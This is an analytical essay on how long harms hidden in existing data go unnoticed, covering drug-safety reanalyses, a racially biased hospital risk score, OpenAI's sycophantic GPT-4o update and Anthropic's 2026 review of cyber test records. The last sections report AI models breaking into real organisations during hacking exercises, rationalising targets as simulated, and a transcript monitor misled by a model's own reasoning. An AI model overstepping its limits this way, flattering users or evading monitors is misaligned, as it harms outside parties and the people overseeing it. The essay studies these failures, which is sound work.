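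MDedge notes that most of the main trials behind an approval have fewer than 1,000 patients and last six months or less, so the data often could not have shown a rare or slow harm. Some warnings also concern harms that later evidence does not confirm. The 32% figure therefore does not show that reviewers missed a harm in a third of new drugs. But it also leaves out every harm that nobody has noticed yet, and Stegenga cites an estimate that doctors and patients fail to report 94% of adverse drug reactions.

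The figure also depends on what counts as a safety problem. Only three of the 123 events in Downing's study were withdrawals. In Canada, companies or regulators withdrew 22 of the 528 new drugs approved from 1990 to 2009, or 4.2%, according to *How safe are new drugs?*

*Reanalyses of randomized clinical trial data* (2014) found 37 published reanalyses that used participant-level data to address the same question as the original trial. Thirteen of them (35%) led to a different conclusion about which patients to treat.

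Most of these changes had nothing to do with a missed harm. Nine of the 13 implied that doctors should treat more patients, three that they should treat different patients, and one that they should treat fewer. The sample is also unrepresentative. Entirely independent researchers did five of the 37 reanalyses, and a researcher who confirms an old result may find it hard to publish. To estimate how often reviewers miss harms, someone would have to reanalyse a random sample of trials and check the suspected harms against later evidence.

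Such a study might also show that regulators rarely learn of a harm through reanalysis. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, looked for the best evidence available before each product's first withdrawal. In 71% of cases it was no stronger than reports of individual patients or similar small studies. Randomised trials or systematic reviews supported only 33 of the 462 withdrawals, about 7%.

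### Hindsight

The people who reanalysed the DES and rofecoxib data already knew that doctors had stopped using the drug or that its maker had withdrawn it. This knowledge may have made the harm look more obvious in the old data than it was.

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff first published experiments on this problem in 1975. An online essay, *Hindsight bias*, describes one of them. Students read about a conflict in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, which had four possible outcomes, such as a British victory or a stalemate. Four groups were each told that a different outcome was the true one, and a fifth group was not told the outcome. The students then estimated how likely they would have thought each outcome.

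Fischhoff (2003), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of the original paper, reports that people who thought they knew the outcome rated it as more likely, even when it was false. They also changed their minds about which facts in the account were relevant. Most did not notice the effect. In two other experiments, people overestimated how much they would have known without being told the outcome and how much others had known.

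*Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications, lists three attempts to repeat these experiments, of which one succeeded and two failed. The successful attempt, from 2021, repeated the second experiment with 890 people. The team behind a failed attempt in 2025 concluded that the original results were hard to replicate.

Even if the psychological effect is small, reanalysts have the advantage of knowing which harm to test for, as Jüni's team did with heart attacks. Fischhoff found a similar pattern in a history of the attack on Pearl Harbor. In *Hindsight bias*, his chapter on how the research began, he recalls that people blamed the naval commander for missing signals that had been hidden among irrelevant information.

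Topol saw the problem with rofecoxib, and Smegal the problem with chlorpyrifos, without knowing the outcome. But a correct warning doesn't prove that the evidence was clear, because people also warn about many products that turn out to be safe. Concealing which patients took the drug, as the Columbia specialists did, protects against bias in classifying events but not in choosing which harm to study.

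Asking whether a fixed rule would have caught the harm is more useful than asking what the original reviewers should have known. Researchers could choose a rule, such as "pool all trials each year and investigate any serious event with a p-value below 0.01", and apply it to the old data on every drug approved in the same decade as rofecoxib. If the rule flags rofecoxib and a manageable number of harmless drugs, regulators could have used it in 2000. If it flags half of all drugs, rofecoxib stood out only in hindsight. Analyses of a single product can't answer this question, so they are better evidence that the harm was in the data than that a competent reviewer would have found it.

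### Reforms and their effect on the lag

The register that GSK opened after the paroxetine lawsuit supplied most of the trials in Nissen and Wolski's analysis. In 2007 Congress required companies and other sponsors to post the results of many trials in a public register. The same law gave the FDA power to order changes to a drug's label, which might have shortened the 14 months between the advisers' meeting on rofecoxib and the new warning. The law also let the FDA require new studies after approval, and it is one of four legal grounds on which the agency can now do so, according to *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics*.

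Data-sharing platforms came later and give researchers individual records instead of totals, but they are awkward to use. Wallach and colleagues analyzed GSK's rosiglitazone trials through a secure server and could save only their code and summary results. Their access ended around the time they submitted their article, and GSK then moved the data to another platform. When a reader questioned their counts, they could not rerun the analysis.

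Wallach and colleagues checked other documents and found that they had undercounted deaths in four trials. For one trial, the company had probably given them an incomplete file of deaths, which can happen when a company removes details that might identify patients. For the other three, they had received no file of deaths and had searched the adverse event records, which marked deaths differently from trial to trial. They say the errors did not change their overall conclusions. They recommend that researchers keep access to the data for a reasonable period, such as five years after publication.

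Onakpoya and colleagues found a median of six years between the first published report of an adverse reaction to a drug and the drug's first withdrawal from the market. For drugs launched after 1960, the median was three years, and the interval did not consistently shorten over time. This interval differs from the detection lag because it starts with a published report, often of a single patient, rather than the date when trial data were sufficient to detect the harm.

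The time from a drug's launch to the first report of a reaction fell, but some of this improvement may not be real. The last withdrawal in the study was in 2013, so a drug launched in 2005 could be included only if it was withdrawn within about eight years. The study therefore misses long delays for recent drugs. This should also make the time from report to withdrawal look shorter, so the lack of a consistent fall there is particularly discouraging.

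Figures for newer drugs are hard to compare with those for older drugs. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* cites an earlier study in which half of all new boxed warnings came within seven years of a drug's introduction. Downing's median of 4.2 years is shorter, but it also covers milder safety communications, and his team followed the drugs for less time.

*Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* reports a median interval of only 2.2 years for cancer drugs that received accelerated approval from 2011 to 2020. The FDA approves such drugs on less evidence, so the interval may be short because reviewers had more left to learn rather than because they learned it faster. Onakpoya's data end in the year GSK began sharing individual records, which is too early to show whether data-sharing platforms have helped.

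## A health-care risk score and a chatbot update: harms in data the developers held

Software developers can also hold records that reveal a harm before anyone recognises it. American hospitals used a commercial risk score to choose patients for extra care. In 2019 outside researchers compared the score with existing medical records and found that it underestimated how sick Black patients were. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed harmful ideas, although some of the company's testers had felt before the launch that something was wrong.

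In both cases the developers relied on a stand-in measure, something easy to record that usually rises and falls with what they want to know. They used medical spending for the risk score and largely users' approval for the chatbot. Drug regulators also use stand-ins. The FDA, for example, approved rosiglitazone because it lowered blood sugar.

### A score that predicted cost

Many American health systems run care management programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The programmes are expensive, so hospitals use software to find the patients likely to benefit most. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply such tools to roughly 200 million Americans a year. In 2019 Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one of the largest such products in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. They did not name it, but the Star Tribune's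 *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019) identified it as Impact Pro, sold by UnitedHealth Group's Optum division.

The software used a year of a patient's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs, to predict their total medical costs in the following year. It did not use race. At the hospital in the study, patients with scores in the top 3% automatically qualified for consideration by the programme. If a patient scored above the 55th percentile, the hospital asked their primary care doctor to consider enrolling them.

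In 2016 the Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used of these products, including this one, and also measured their accuracy by how well they predicted cost.

### Comparing the score with recorded illness

Obermeyer and colleagues had the scores and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. All of them had insurance. The analysis went roughly as follows:

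1. They took each patient's score for a given year, which the software had calculated from the previous year's claims.
2. They counted the chronic illnesses in the patient's medical record for that year, and collected blood pressure readings and laboratory results.
3. They compared the illnesses of Black and White patients who had the same score.
4. They compared the medical costs of Black and White patients who had the same score.
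5. They compared the costs of Black and White patients who had the same number of illnesses.

At the 97th percentile, the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, 26% more than the average of 3.8 for White patients. At any given score, Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

The fourth comparison showed almost no difference. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. Anyone who tested the score only against costs would have concluded that it treated the two groups alike. But in the fifth comparison, Black patients cost on average $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of illnesses.

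The researchers then simulated a selection without the bias. They replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the next two candidates for a swap were equally sick. The share of Black patients in the selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

This figure measures the size of the bias, but better software would probably not raise the share that far. The simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which software can only predict. It also replaced White patients only with Black patients, never with sicker White ones. The researchers trained three programs, each to predict a different outcome, that give a more realistic guide. The table shows what the top 3% of patients chosen by each program accounted for. Avoidable costs are those from emergency visits and hospital stays.

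| Outcome predicted | Share of total costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic illnesses | Black patients among those chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The choice of outcome changed the first three measures by only a few percentage points, but it nearly doubled the share of Black patients. Total cost was arguably the wrong target even for a hospital that wanted only to save money. Care management works mainly by preventing medical crises, but it increases spending on some other services, such as primary care. The program that predicted avoidable costs was better than the one that predicted total cost at finding patients whose crises would be expensive, and one and a half times as many of the patients it found were Black.

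### Why cost was a poor stand-in for need

Suppose a health system spends $1,000 a year on each illness of a White patient and $800 on each illness of a Black patient. A White patient with four illnesses and a Black patient with five will each cost $4,000. Software that predicts cost perfectly will give them the same score, although the Black patient is sicker. Neither making the predictions more accurate nor withholding the patient's race can correct this error, because the software predicts cost rather than illness.

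The hospital's records showed a similar pattern, with Black patients averaging 58% more chronic illnesses than White patients but only 12% higher costs. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest two broad reasons. Poverty makes it harder to get care, even for people with insurance, because they may lack transport or be unable to leave work or children. Race may also affect care directly, through discrimination by doctors or patients' distrust of them. In a randomised trial the researchers cite, Black patients took up more of the recommended preventive care when their doctor was Black.

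Cost was still a reasonable first choice, because sicker patients cost more on average, insurers already record every payment, and the programmes are partly meant to save money. The mistake was to use cost both to train the software and to judge it. Testing how well the software predicts cost can't show whether cost reflects need. The developers had good reason to check whether it did, because researchers had known for at least two decades that the health system spent less on Black patients with the same needs.

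### What the maker and regulators did

The researchers contacted the maker after finishing their analysis. The maker repeated it on 3,695,943 insured patients across the country and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than White patients with the same scores. The researchers then suggested training the software to predict a combination of health and cost. Training it this way reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758 illnesses. The researchers began working with the maker, unpaid, on a version for future release.

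UnitedHealth publicly defended the product, telling the Star Tribune that the cost model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". This was true, but hospitals were using the predictions to decide who needed care. The company added in Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias* that the score was only one of many pieces of information for selecting patients, and that the doctor's knowledge of the patient mattered most.

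Obermeyer and colleagues had already tested how much doctors' judgement reduced the score's bias. Of the patients the hospital enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, while choosing those with the most predicted illnesses would have given 26.9%. The doctors had therefore corrected very little of the bias.

Cynthia Burghard, an industry analyst, asked whether the fault lay in the tool or in how one medical centre had used it. The maker's national analysis strongly suggests that the scores had the same problem elsewhere, though other hospitals may have relied on them less. Burghard also described the product as a rules-based system rather than artificial intelligence, but a stand-in measure can mislead users of either kind of system.

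On 25 October 2019, New York's financial and health regulators told UnitedHealth to show that the product was not discriminatory or stop using it. They wrote that discriminatory results were unlawful "whether intentional or not". In 2024 the state's financial regulator told insurers to assess AI systems for unfair discrimination before using them, according to Newsday's *Insurers must test AI for bias, New York State says*. The 2024 instructions concerned underwriting and pricing, so they do not directly cover a hospital choosing patients for extra care.

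In 2020, Congress asked a health research agency to review algorithms based on race and ethnicity, according to *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias*. A review limited to algorithms that use race as an input would miss products like Impact Pro.

In 2024, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a broader rule prohibiting discrimination through "patient care decision support tools" (Federal Register, 2024). The rule covers tools that make recommendations about care and disease management, according to *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, so it would probably cover a score like this one. Hospitals had to make reasonable efforts to identify their uses of such tools and comply by 1 May 2025. But the American College of Radiology's *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center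 Stage* notes that a reorganisation of HHS had made its enforcement plans unclear.

In June 2026 HHS (2026) announced that a court had struck down the rule's provisions on gender identity but that its core protections remained. The next month HHS (2026) ended liability for disparate impact under the separate regulations implementing Title VI of the Civil Rights Act. As LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* explains, those regulations had prohibited conduct with a discriminatory effect as well as intentional discrimination. Nobody has shown that Impact Pro's makers intended to discriminate, so the change removes one of the more obvious federal grounds for challenging a similar score. It is unclear how the change will affect the 2024 rule on decision tools.

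Researchers now treat the score as a standard example of "label bias", the error of training software to predict a distorted stand-in for the true outcome. The 2024 study *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* calls the case well known and examines how the choice of inputs, as well as the outcome, affects which patients a score identifies.

### The GPT-4o update

GPT-4o was the model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week in April 2025. OpenAI trains such models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, a system rates them using several reward signals, and training makes highly rated responses more likely. Among other changes, the April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

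According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. When a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations about hunger and dizziness, ChatGPT supplied them, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*. OpenAI believes that the changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check.

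The company had checked the model in several ways before the launch.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users; also answers about subjects such as suicide and health | No failure serious enough to block the launch |
| A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new model | Ratings, preferences and patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |
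| Expert testing, in which staff talked with the model | Whether its behaviour felt right | Some testers felt that it was slightly off |
| Evaluation of sycophancy | Excessive flattery and agreement | No such test existed in the launch process |

The last row is surprising because OpenAI already knew about the problem. Its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy. Staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model. But nobody had turned this work into a test that an update had to pass.

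### How OpenAI weighed its testers' doubts

The expert testers did not report sycophancy by name, and some were more concerned about a change in the model's tone and style. The company had to weigh favourable scores against a vague sense among some experienced staff that something was wrong. It launched the update because users who had tried it responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

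OpenAI gave the A/B test too much weight. The company had trained the update partly on users' ratings, then used similar ratings to help decide whether the update was an improvement. If people tend to rate flattery highly, training on their ratings will make the model more flattering, and a test based on their ratings will show the change as an improvement. Hospitals and actuaries made much the same mistake when they judged a model trained on costs by how well it predicted costs.

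A larger A/B test might still have missed the harm. Suppose a man tells ChatGPT that he plans to quit his job and put his savings into a doubtful business. He may give a thumbs-up to an enthusiastic reply and a thumbs-down to a cautious one. If the business fails, the harm comes months later, and he is unlikely to go back and change the rating. With more users like him, OpenAI would measure their approval more precisely but learn no more about the harm.

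It is harder to judge how much weight the testers' doubts deserved. If testers feel that something is slightly off before most launches, their remarks are weak evidence of a problem with any particular one. OpenAI has not reported how often testers raised similar doubts about updates that caused no trouble. Hindsight may also make the remarks seem more significant than they were.

Even so, the company could have delayed the update without abandoning it, while someone asked the testers what bothered them and checked a sample of the model's responses for flattery. The previous version was working, so a short delay would have been a small problem compared with the risk of giving bad advice to a very large number of people.

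OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Staff changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the flattery, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, appeared on 29 April. It attributed the behaviour to too much emphasis on short-term feedback and did not mention the testers' doubts. The software developer Simon Willison called it "relatively thin". In a second explanation, published on 2 May, OpenAI disclosed the doubts and its decision to launch anyway. Willison (2025) was much more positive about this one. OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's judgement and the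 A/B results look good.

### How well the two cases fit the pattern

The table applies the four conditions for a harm that existing data could have revealed.

| Condition | Risk score | GPT-4o update |
|---|---|---|
| The data existed | Yes, in records from 2013 to 2015 | Partly; the testers' remarks existed, and the test responses may have shown the flattery |
| The method existed | Yes, comparing averages at the same score | Yes, reading responses and checking them for flattery |
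| The original reviewers did not report the harm | Yes | Yes, though some testers sensed a problem |
| The harm is real | The maker confirmed the bias, but nobody measured its effect on patients' health | OpenAI confirmed the behaviour, but nobody knows how many people it hurt |

The risk score is a good example of a harm that went undetected after the data to test for it existed. If the data were sufficient by the end of 2015, the harm went undetected for almost four years. The delay may have been longer, since the maker had its own national data and the comparison needed no new technique. The main gap in the evidence is that Obermeyer and colleagues assumed, as the hospitals did, that the sickest patients would benefit most from the programme. Their study shows that the score passed over sicker Black patients, but not how many of them became more ill or died as a result.

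The chatbot update is a weaker example, because OpenAI recognised the harm from the model's behaviour after launch, not by reanalysing its earlier tests. That makes it more like the many drug withdrawals that began with reports about individual patients. Whether a reanalysis would have revealed the harm depends on how much flattery the test responses contained, which OpenAI has not disclosed.

The update's lag was about two days from the end of the release, plus however long the company had held the testers' remarks. But this covers only the sycophancy that the update added. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a critical commentary, argues that ChatGPT had been reinforcing some users' delusions for a while and that the update made the problem much worse. If so, OpenAI took far longer than two days to recognise the wider problem.

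Much of the difference between the two lags comes from who could see the harm. ChatGPT's users could read the flattery and post examples. A Black patient with five illnesses could not know that a White patient with four had received the same score, and a doctor who saw one patient at a time could not easily notice the pattern either. Even with the chatbot, users were more likely to complain about flattery they found absurd than about flattery they believed.

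## Anthropic's second reading of its cyber test records

In July 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, searched the records of its past hacking tests and found that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during exercises meant to be simulations. The earliest intrusion was in April. Anthropic found this harm in test data it already held, unlike the flattery in OpenAI's GPT-4o update, which OpenAI recognised only after launch.

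Anthropic then corrected its account twice. In August it found a fourth intrusion, from January, among records that its first search had missed. In September it withdrew much of its original explanation after analysing the first three cases more thoroughly.

### What a test run records

Before releasing a model, developers test how well it can hack so they know what safeguards it needs. One common test is a "capture the flag" exercise, in which the model receives a fictional scenario and must break into a practice machine to retrieve a hidden piece of information, the flag. Released models have filters that block hacking, but developers often switch these off during tests to measure what the model can do without them. Each attempt at an exercise is called a run.

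Each run leaves a transcript of the instructions, the model's written reasoning, its actions and their results. The runs that led to the intrusions each involved 10 to 34 hours of work, and one transcript has more than 2,000 actions. Irregular, the company that built these exercises, writes in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that testers usually carry out thousands of runs before a release and have 48 to 72 hours to deliver the results. On that schedule, nobody can read more than a small fraction of the transcripts.

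### The first search

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Anthropic then searched its own cyber test records. Staff began the search on 23 July and stopped all cyber tests that day. By the next day they had identified three incidents among 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet. When Anthropic published its account on 30 July, it had contacted two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

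All the incidents happened in exercises that Irregular built. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open. The instructions also set no limits on where a model could look for the flag. The table includes the fourth incident, which Anthropic found later.

| Model | Runs | What it did to outsiders | How its reasoning described the target |
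|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems, then entered a security company's database | Simulated |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Took user data from a company with almost the same name as the fictional target | Real, but part of the exercise |
| Internal research model | 1 | Broke into one company's systems, then stopped | Simulated, until it recognised the company |
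| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Took control of an outside machine and read one person's personal information | Part of the exercise |

The figure of 15 systems probably overstates the damage. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that install new software to check it for threats.

The first three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs searched, or about 1 in 23,500. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but had generally used automated tools to review only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It did not say how large the samples were. A random 1% sample would have had about a 6% chance of including at least one of the six, and a 10% sample about a 47% chance.

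A reviewer who read one of the six might still have missed the intrusion. Irregular points out that ordinary monitoring tools flag the hacking that these exercises require, and that the intrusions usually came hundreds of steps into a run. Anthropic later tried the filters from its released models on three of the transcripts. The filters raised an alarm almost at once, probably because the instructions described a hacking exercise. If so, they would flag every such run and couldn't identify the few that went wrong.

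METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had a related problem with its own security. In March, attackers stole one of its access keys and used about $600,000 worth of AI services over three weeks. METR's staff did not recognise the theft because they were accustomed to heavy usage and odd error messages from large tests (METR, 2026).

Anthropic could have avoided much of this difficulty by asking only which runs had contacted the public internet when they should have had no connection. Answering that question did not require separating acceptable hacking from unacceptable hacking. A simple text search for public addresses would have produced a list to check, and Anthropic could have run one in January. OpenAI's disclosure gave it a reason to ask, much as the VIGOR trial had led Jüni's team to examine heart attacks.

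### The transcripts it missed

Anthropic said in September that it had relied on an "agentic search", in which an AI model chooses many of the steps itself, because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose any incidents quickly. The search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access, and this set included the January intrusion. Staff found the set in August while assembling records for METR, which Anthropic had approached about an independent investigation.

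Anthropic seems to have erred in choosing which transcripts to read, rather than in how it read them. European regulators had a similar problem because companies never sent them some pesticide studies. Anthropic, however, already had the records it had missed, and it found them because it had to prepare a complete set for someone else.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including tests unrelated to hacking and records from training. It first scanned them all for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, that had such signs. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

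This is reassuring only if the search would have detected another intrusion. Finding all four known cases is some evidence that it would, but a search that misses half of all intrusions would still find all four about 6% of the time, so the result doesn't rule out such a search at the 95% level. The evidence is also weaker because Anthropic knew about the four cases when it designed the search. The search probably detects most intrusions like these, because they leave web addresses in the transcript, but it could be worse at finding a different kind.

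### Operational failure or misalignment

In its July account, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a test, and alignment is the extent to which a model behaves as its developers intend. On this view, the models attacked real organisations because they mistook them, arguably with good reason, for part of a simulation. The main evidence was that the models had written in their reasoning that the targets were simulated.

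By 31 August, Anthropic was attributing the incidents to two faults in the models as well as to poor security. On 9 September it published a full assessment, in which it called these faults biased reasoning and recklessness. Biased reasoning meant interpreting evidence in whatever way justified carrying on, and recklessness meant continuing to pursue a task even when this could cause harm. The company said it should not have relied on Claude's own statements to make such strong claims about what Claude believed.

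Much of the new evidence came from resampling, in which investigators take an old transcript, cut it off at a chosen point, change something in it and let the model continue from there many times. They then compare these continuations with continuations of the unedited transcript to see whether the change affects what the model does next. Anthropic could have done this in July, since it had the transcripts and the models.

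### Tests on the most serious case

Mythos 5 wrote throughout its run that the internet it could reach was simulated. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the results of its actions one at a time, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of these results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such signs in only about 1% of its actions.

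This comparison exaggerates the bias, because the copies had not read the instruction that there was no internet access. A model that relies on its instructions should initially assign a low probability to a real connection, but raise it as evidence accumulates. Suppose it starts with a 1% probability that the systems are real, then finds five independent signs, each three times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. By Bayes' theorem, the probability should rise to about 71%. It should rise by less if the signs are related, as they would be if the testers had built one very detailed imitation of the internet.

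The edited replays are stronger evidence because they measure what the model did. Anthropic replayed the test from just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the malicious software, and added signs that the internet was real. With these signs, the model wrote that its target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%. Yet it acted outside the test environment in about 45% of replays with or without them. If it had gone ahead only because it thought the target was simulated, the added doubt should have made it stop more often.

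Telling the model plainly that one of the systems was live on the public internet stopped it from publishing the software as planned, although in 22% of these replays it looked for a simulated way to do so. Reminders about the limits of the exercise also worked, but only briefly. The model stopped in 90% of replays when a reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when it had taken three more steps since the reminder.

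Whether the model privately recognised that the internet was real is much less certain. When Anthropic asked whether its actions could cause real harm, the model answered yes 13% of the time, and 27% of the time when told that nobody would read the answer. Anthropic also used experimental tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. These described a real environment at 44 of the 234 actions where the model had written of a simulation, but the tools can invent things, and the company called the results inconclusive. The evidence that the model was reckless is stronger than the evidence that it was hiding what it knew.

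### Why the other models went ahead or stopped

In July, Anthropic was somewhat encouraged that the internal research model, the newest of the three, stopped once it recognised a real company. Anthropic cautiously suggested that more advanced models might behave better. In September, it replayed the transcript from the point where the model recognised the company, for up to ten more actions, and the model stopped in only 5.5% of replays. The single original run could not show how likely the model was to stop.

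The model might still have stopped later. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in each stretch of ten actions, it would stop within 100 actions about 43% of the time. But Anthropic notes that it could have continued indefinitely if whatever made it continue once also made it continue the next time.

Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company had agreed to take part. Further evidence that the company was real made no difference, since the model already accepted that. In the unedited replays, it interacted with the company's systems about 69% of the time. This fell to 23% when Anthropic added a notice that access was not permitted, and to zero when the user's instructions prohibited it. Its main fault was that it rarely considered whether it had permission.

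Operational mistakes still contributed a good deal. The early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its practice target unreachable and tried to end the exercise, but a fault in the harness prevented it. It tried to quit seven more times. The internal research model also lost its target, because the test environment shut the machine down after 24 hours. When Anthropic replayed that moment and gave the model a way to end an impossible task without penalty, the model used it every time. Clearer instructions and a working way to quit might have prevented some of the harm without any change to the models.

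### A monitor that accepted the model's explanation

Anthropic also checked whether its monitors would have caught the first three incidents. One monitor is an AI system that reads transcripts after a run and looks for sabotage or extreme recklessness. It would probably have missed the Mythos 5 case, the most serious incident. It flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to conclude that everything was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%. The 2001 article on Study 329 had similarly relied too heavily on the treating doctors' explanations.

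If the reasoning were removed from every transcript, the monitor would miss the internal research model, which it flagged only when the reasoning was included, apparently because the model had written there about the harm it was causing. Running the monitor on each transcript both with and without the reasoning, and investigating if either version raised an alarm, would have caught all three incidents. This would also produce more false alarms, and Anthropic would have to measure how many before using it on millions of transcripts.

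After the incidents, Anthropic built monitors that can block an action before it happens. They reliably caught this behaviour in the company's tests, but Anthropic designed them with these incidents in mind, so the result is weak evidence of how they would perform on a new kind of failure.

### A small difference before release

Anthropic also had some evidence about Mythos 5 before releasing it. It disclosed that it had trained two versions of the model. Training for the first included a few exercises meant to teach it to respect limits, for example by rewarding it for accepting that a task was impossible. Training for the second left them out, partly because staff suspected that the exercises made the model lazy.

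The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the range Anthropic had seen between earlier training runs. Employees found this version much more usable, and Anthropic released it. OpenAI had made a similar choice with the GPT-4o update, when it gave users' approval more weight than its testers' doubts.

A difference small enough to be due to chance can also be real, as the DES and paroxetine trials showed. More replays or harder tests might have shown whether this one was. Anthropic later trained another version of Mythos 5 with a larger set of these exercises and scored both versions for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where 1 is best. The new version averaged 2.8 and the released model 4.1. Anthropic now considers leaving the exercises out a mistake. The comparison doesn't show exactly how much difference the original few would have made,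 because the new set was larger.

The training records contained hints of the same behaviour. In about 1 in 4,000 of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model justified reckless or dishonest actions on the grounds that its surroundings were simulated. They were simulated, so the behaviour caused no harm in training. Anthropic had described milder forms of biased reasoning in earlier reports on its models, but it did not measure the problem closely until it investigated the incidents.

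### Whether to accept the new explanation

The September assessment is Anthropic's account of its own product. The company has published the Mythos 5 transcript, which lets outsiders check part of the most important analysis, but it withheld the others in July to protect the affected organisations. It also used AI models to classify most of the replays and could not check all of their judgements by hand. Anthropic advises caution about the exact percentages and is more confident in comparisons between edited and unedited transcripts.

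The admission of misalignment is fairly credible, because it hurts the company more than the July explanation did. Anthropic's more favourable conclusions, that such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use and that its newer models are better, need more outside checking. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. But the models usually suspected, correctly, that they were in a simulation, so these figures may not predict what they would do to a real company.

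Others put more of the blame on the tests. Irregular said the incident involving the similarly named company revealed nothing particularly notable about any specific model's behaviour. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* calls the incidents a problem in the evaluation supply chain, since one partner had built all the exercises. This view has some support, because OpenAI (2026) reported that one of its models attacked a real website in an Irregular exercise after mistaking it for the fictional target. If models from different companies make the same mistake in the same environment, the environment is probably part of the cause.

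The best evidence that the environment was not the whole cause comes from a July test by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body. AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model tried to insert malicious code into a real software project. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that AISI found the model continued even when told that its target was a real person unrelated to the test. When Anthropic replayed that case, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, and three other models did so between 0% and 13% of the time. These results support the September explanation, but they also cast doubt on one of its more reassuring findings, that Mythos 5 mostly stops when told plainly that a target is real.

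METR is investigating the four incidents separately. Anthropic agreed to give it transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to let employees share confidential information with it. The initial agreement was for eight weeks, with the option to extend. On 5 November METR published a report on how fast Anthropic's research is progressing, but The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this is separate from its work on the hacking incidents. METR does not appear to have published its findings on the incidents yet. Its findings on Opus 4.7 and the internal research model would be especially useful because outsiders cannot read those models' transcripts.

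### What other organisations found

Anthropic urged other developers to search their own records. The table compares its delays with the cases that others have reported.

| Case | When the runs took place | How the organisation found out | Detection lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first three incidents | From April 2026 | Search of past runs, 24 July | Up to three or four months |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January 2026 | Assembling records for METR, August | Six to eight months |
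| OpenAI, Irregular's exercises | Unknown | Irregular told it on 29 July | Cannot be calculated |
| AISI, its own tests | From 25 July 2026 | Security monitoring, 28 July | At most three days |

OpenAI learned of the problem in Irregular's exercises from Irregular, not from its own search. AISI told OpenAI about its case on 3 August because it had been testing one of OpenAI's models too. Irregular said that a few of its customers were affected but did not name them. Kumari mentions a similar incident involving Meta's model Muse Spark. METR did an initial scan of its own tests and found no evidence that a model had hacked an outsider.

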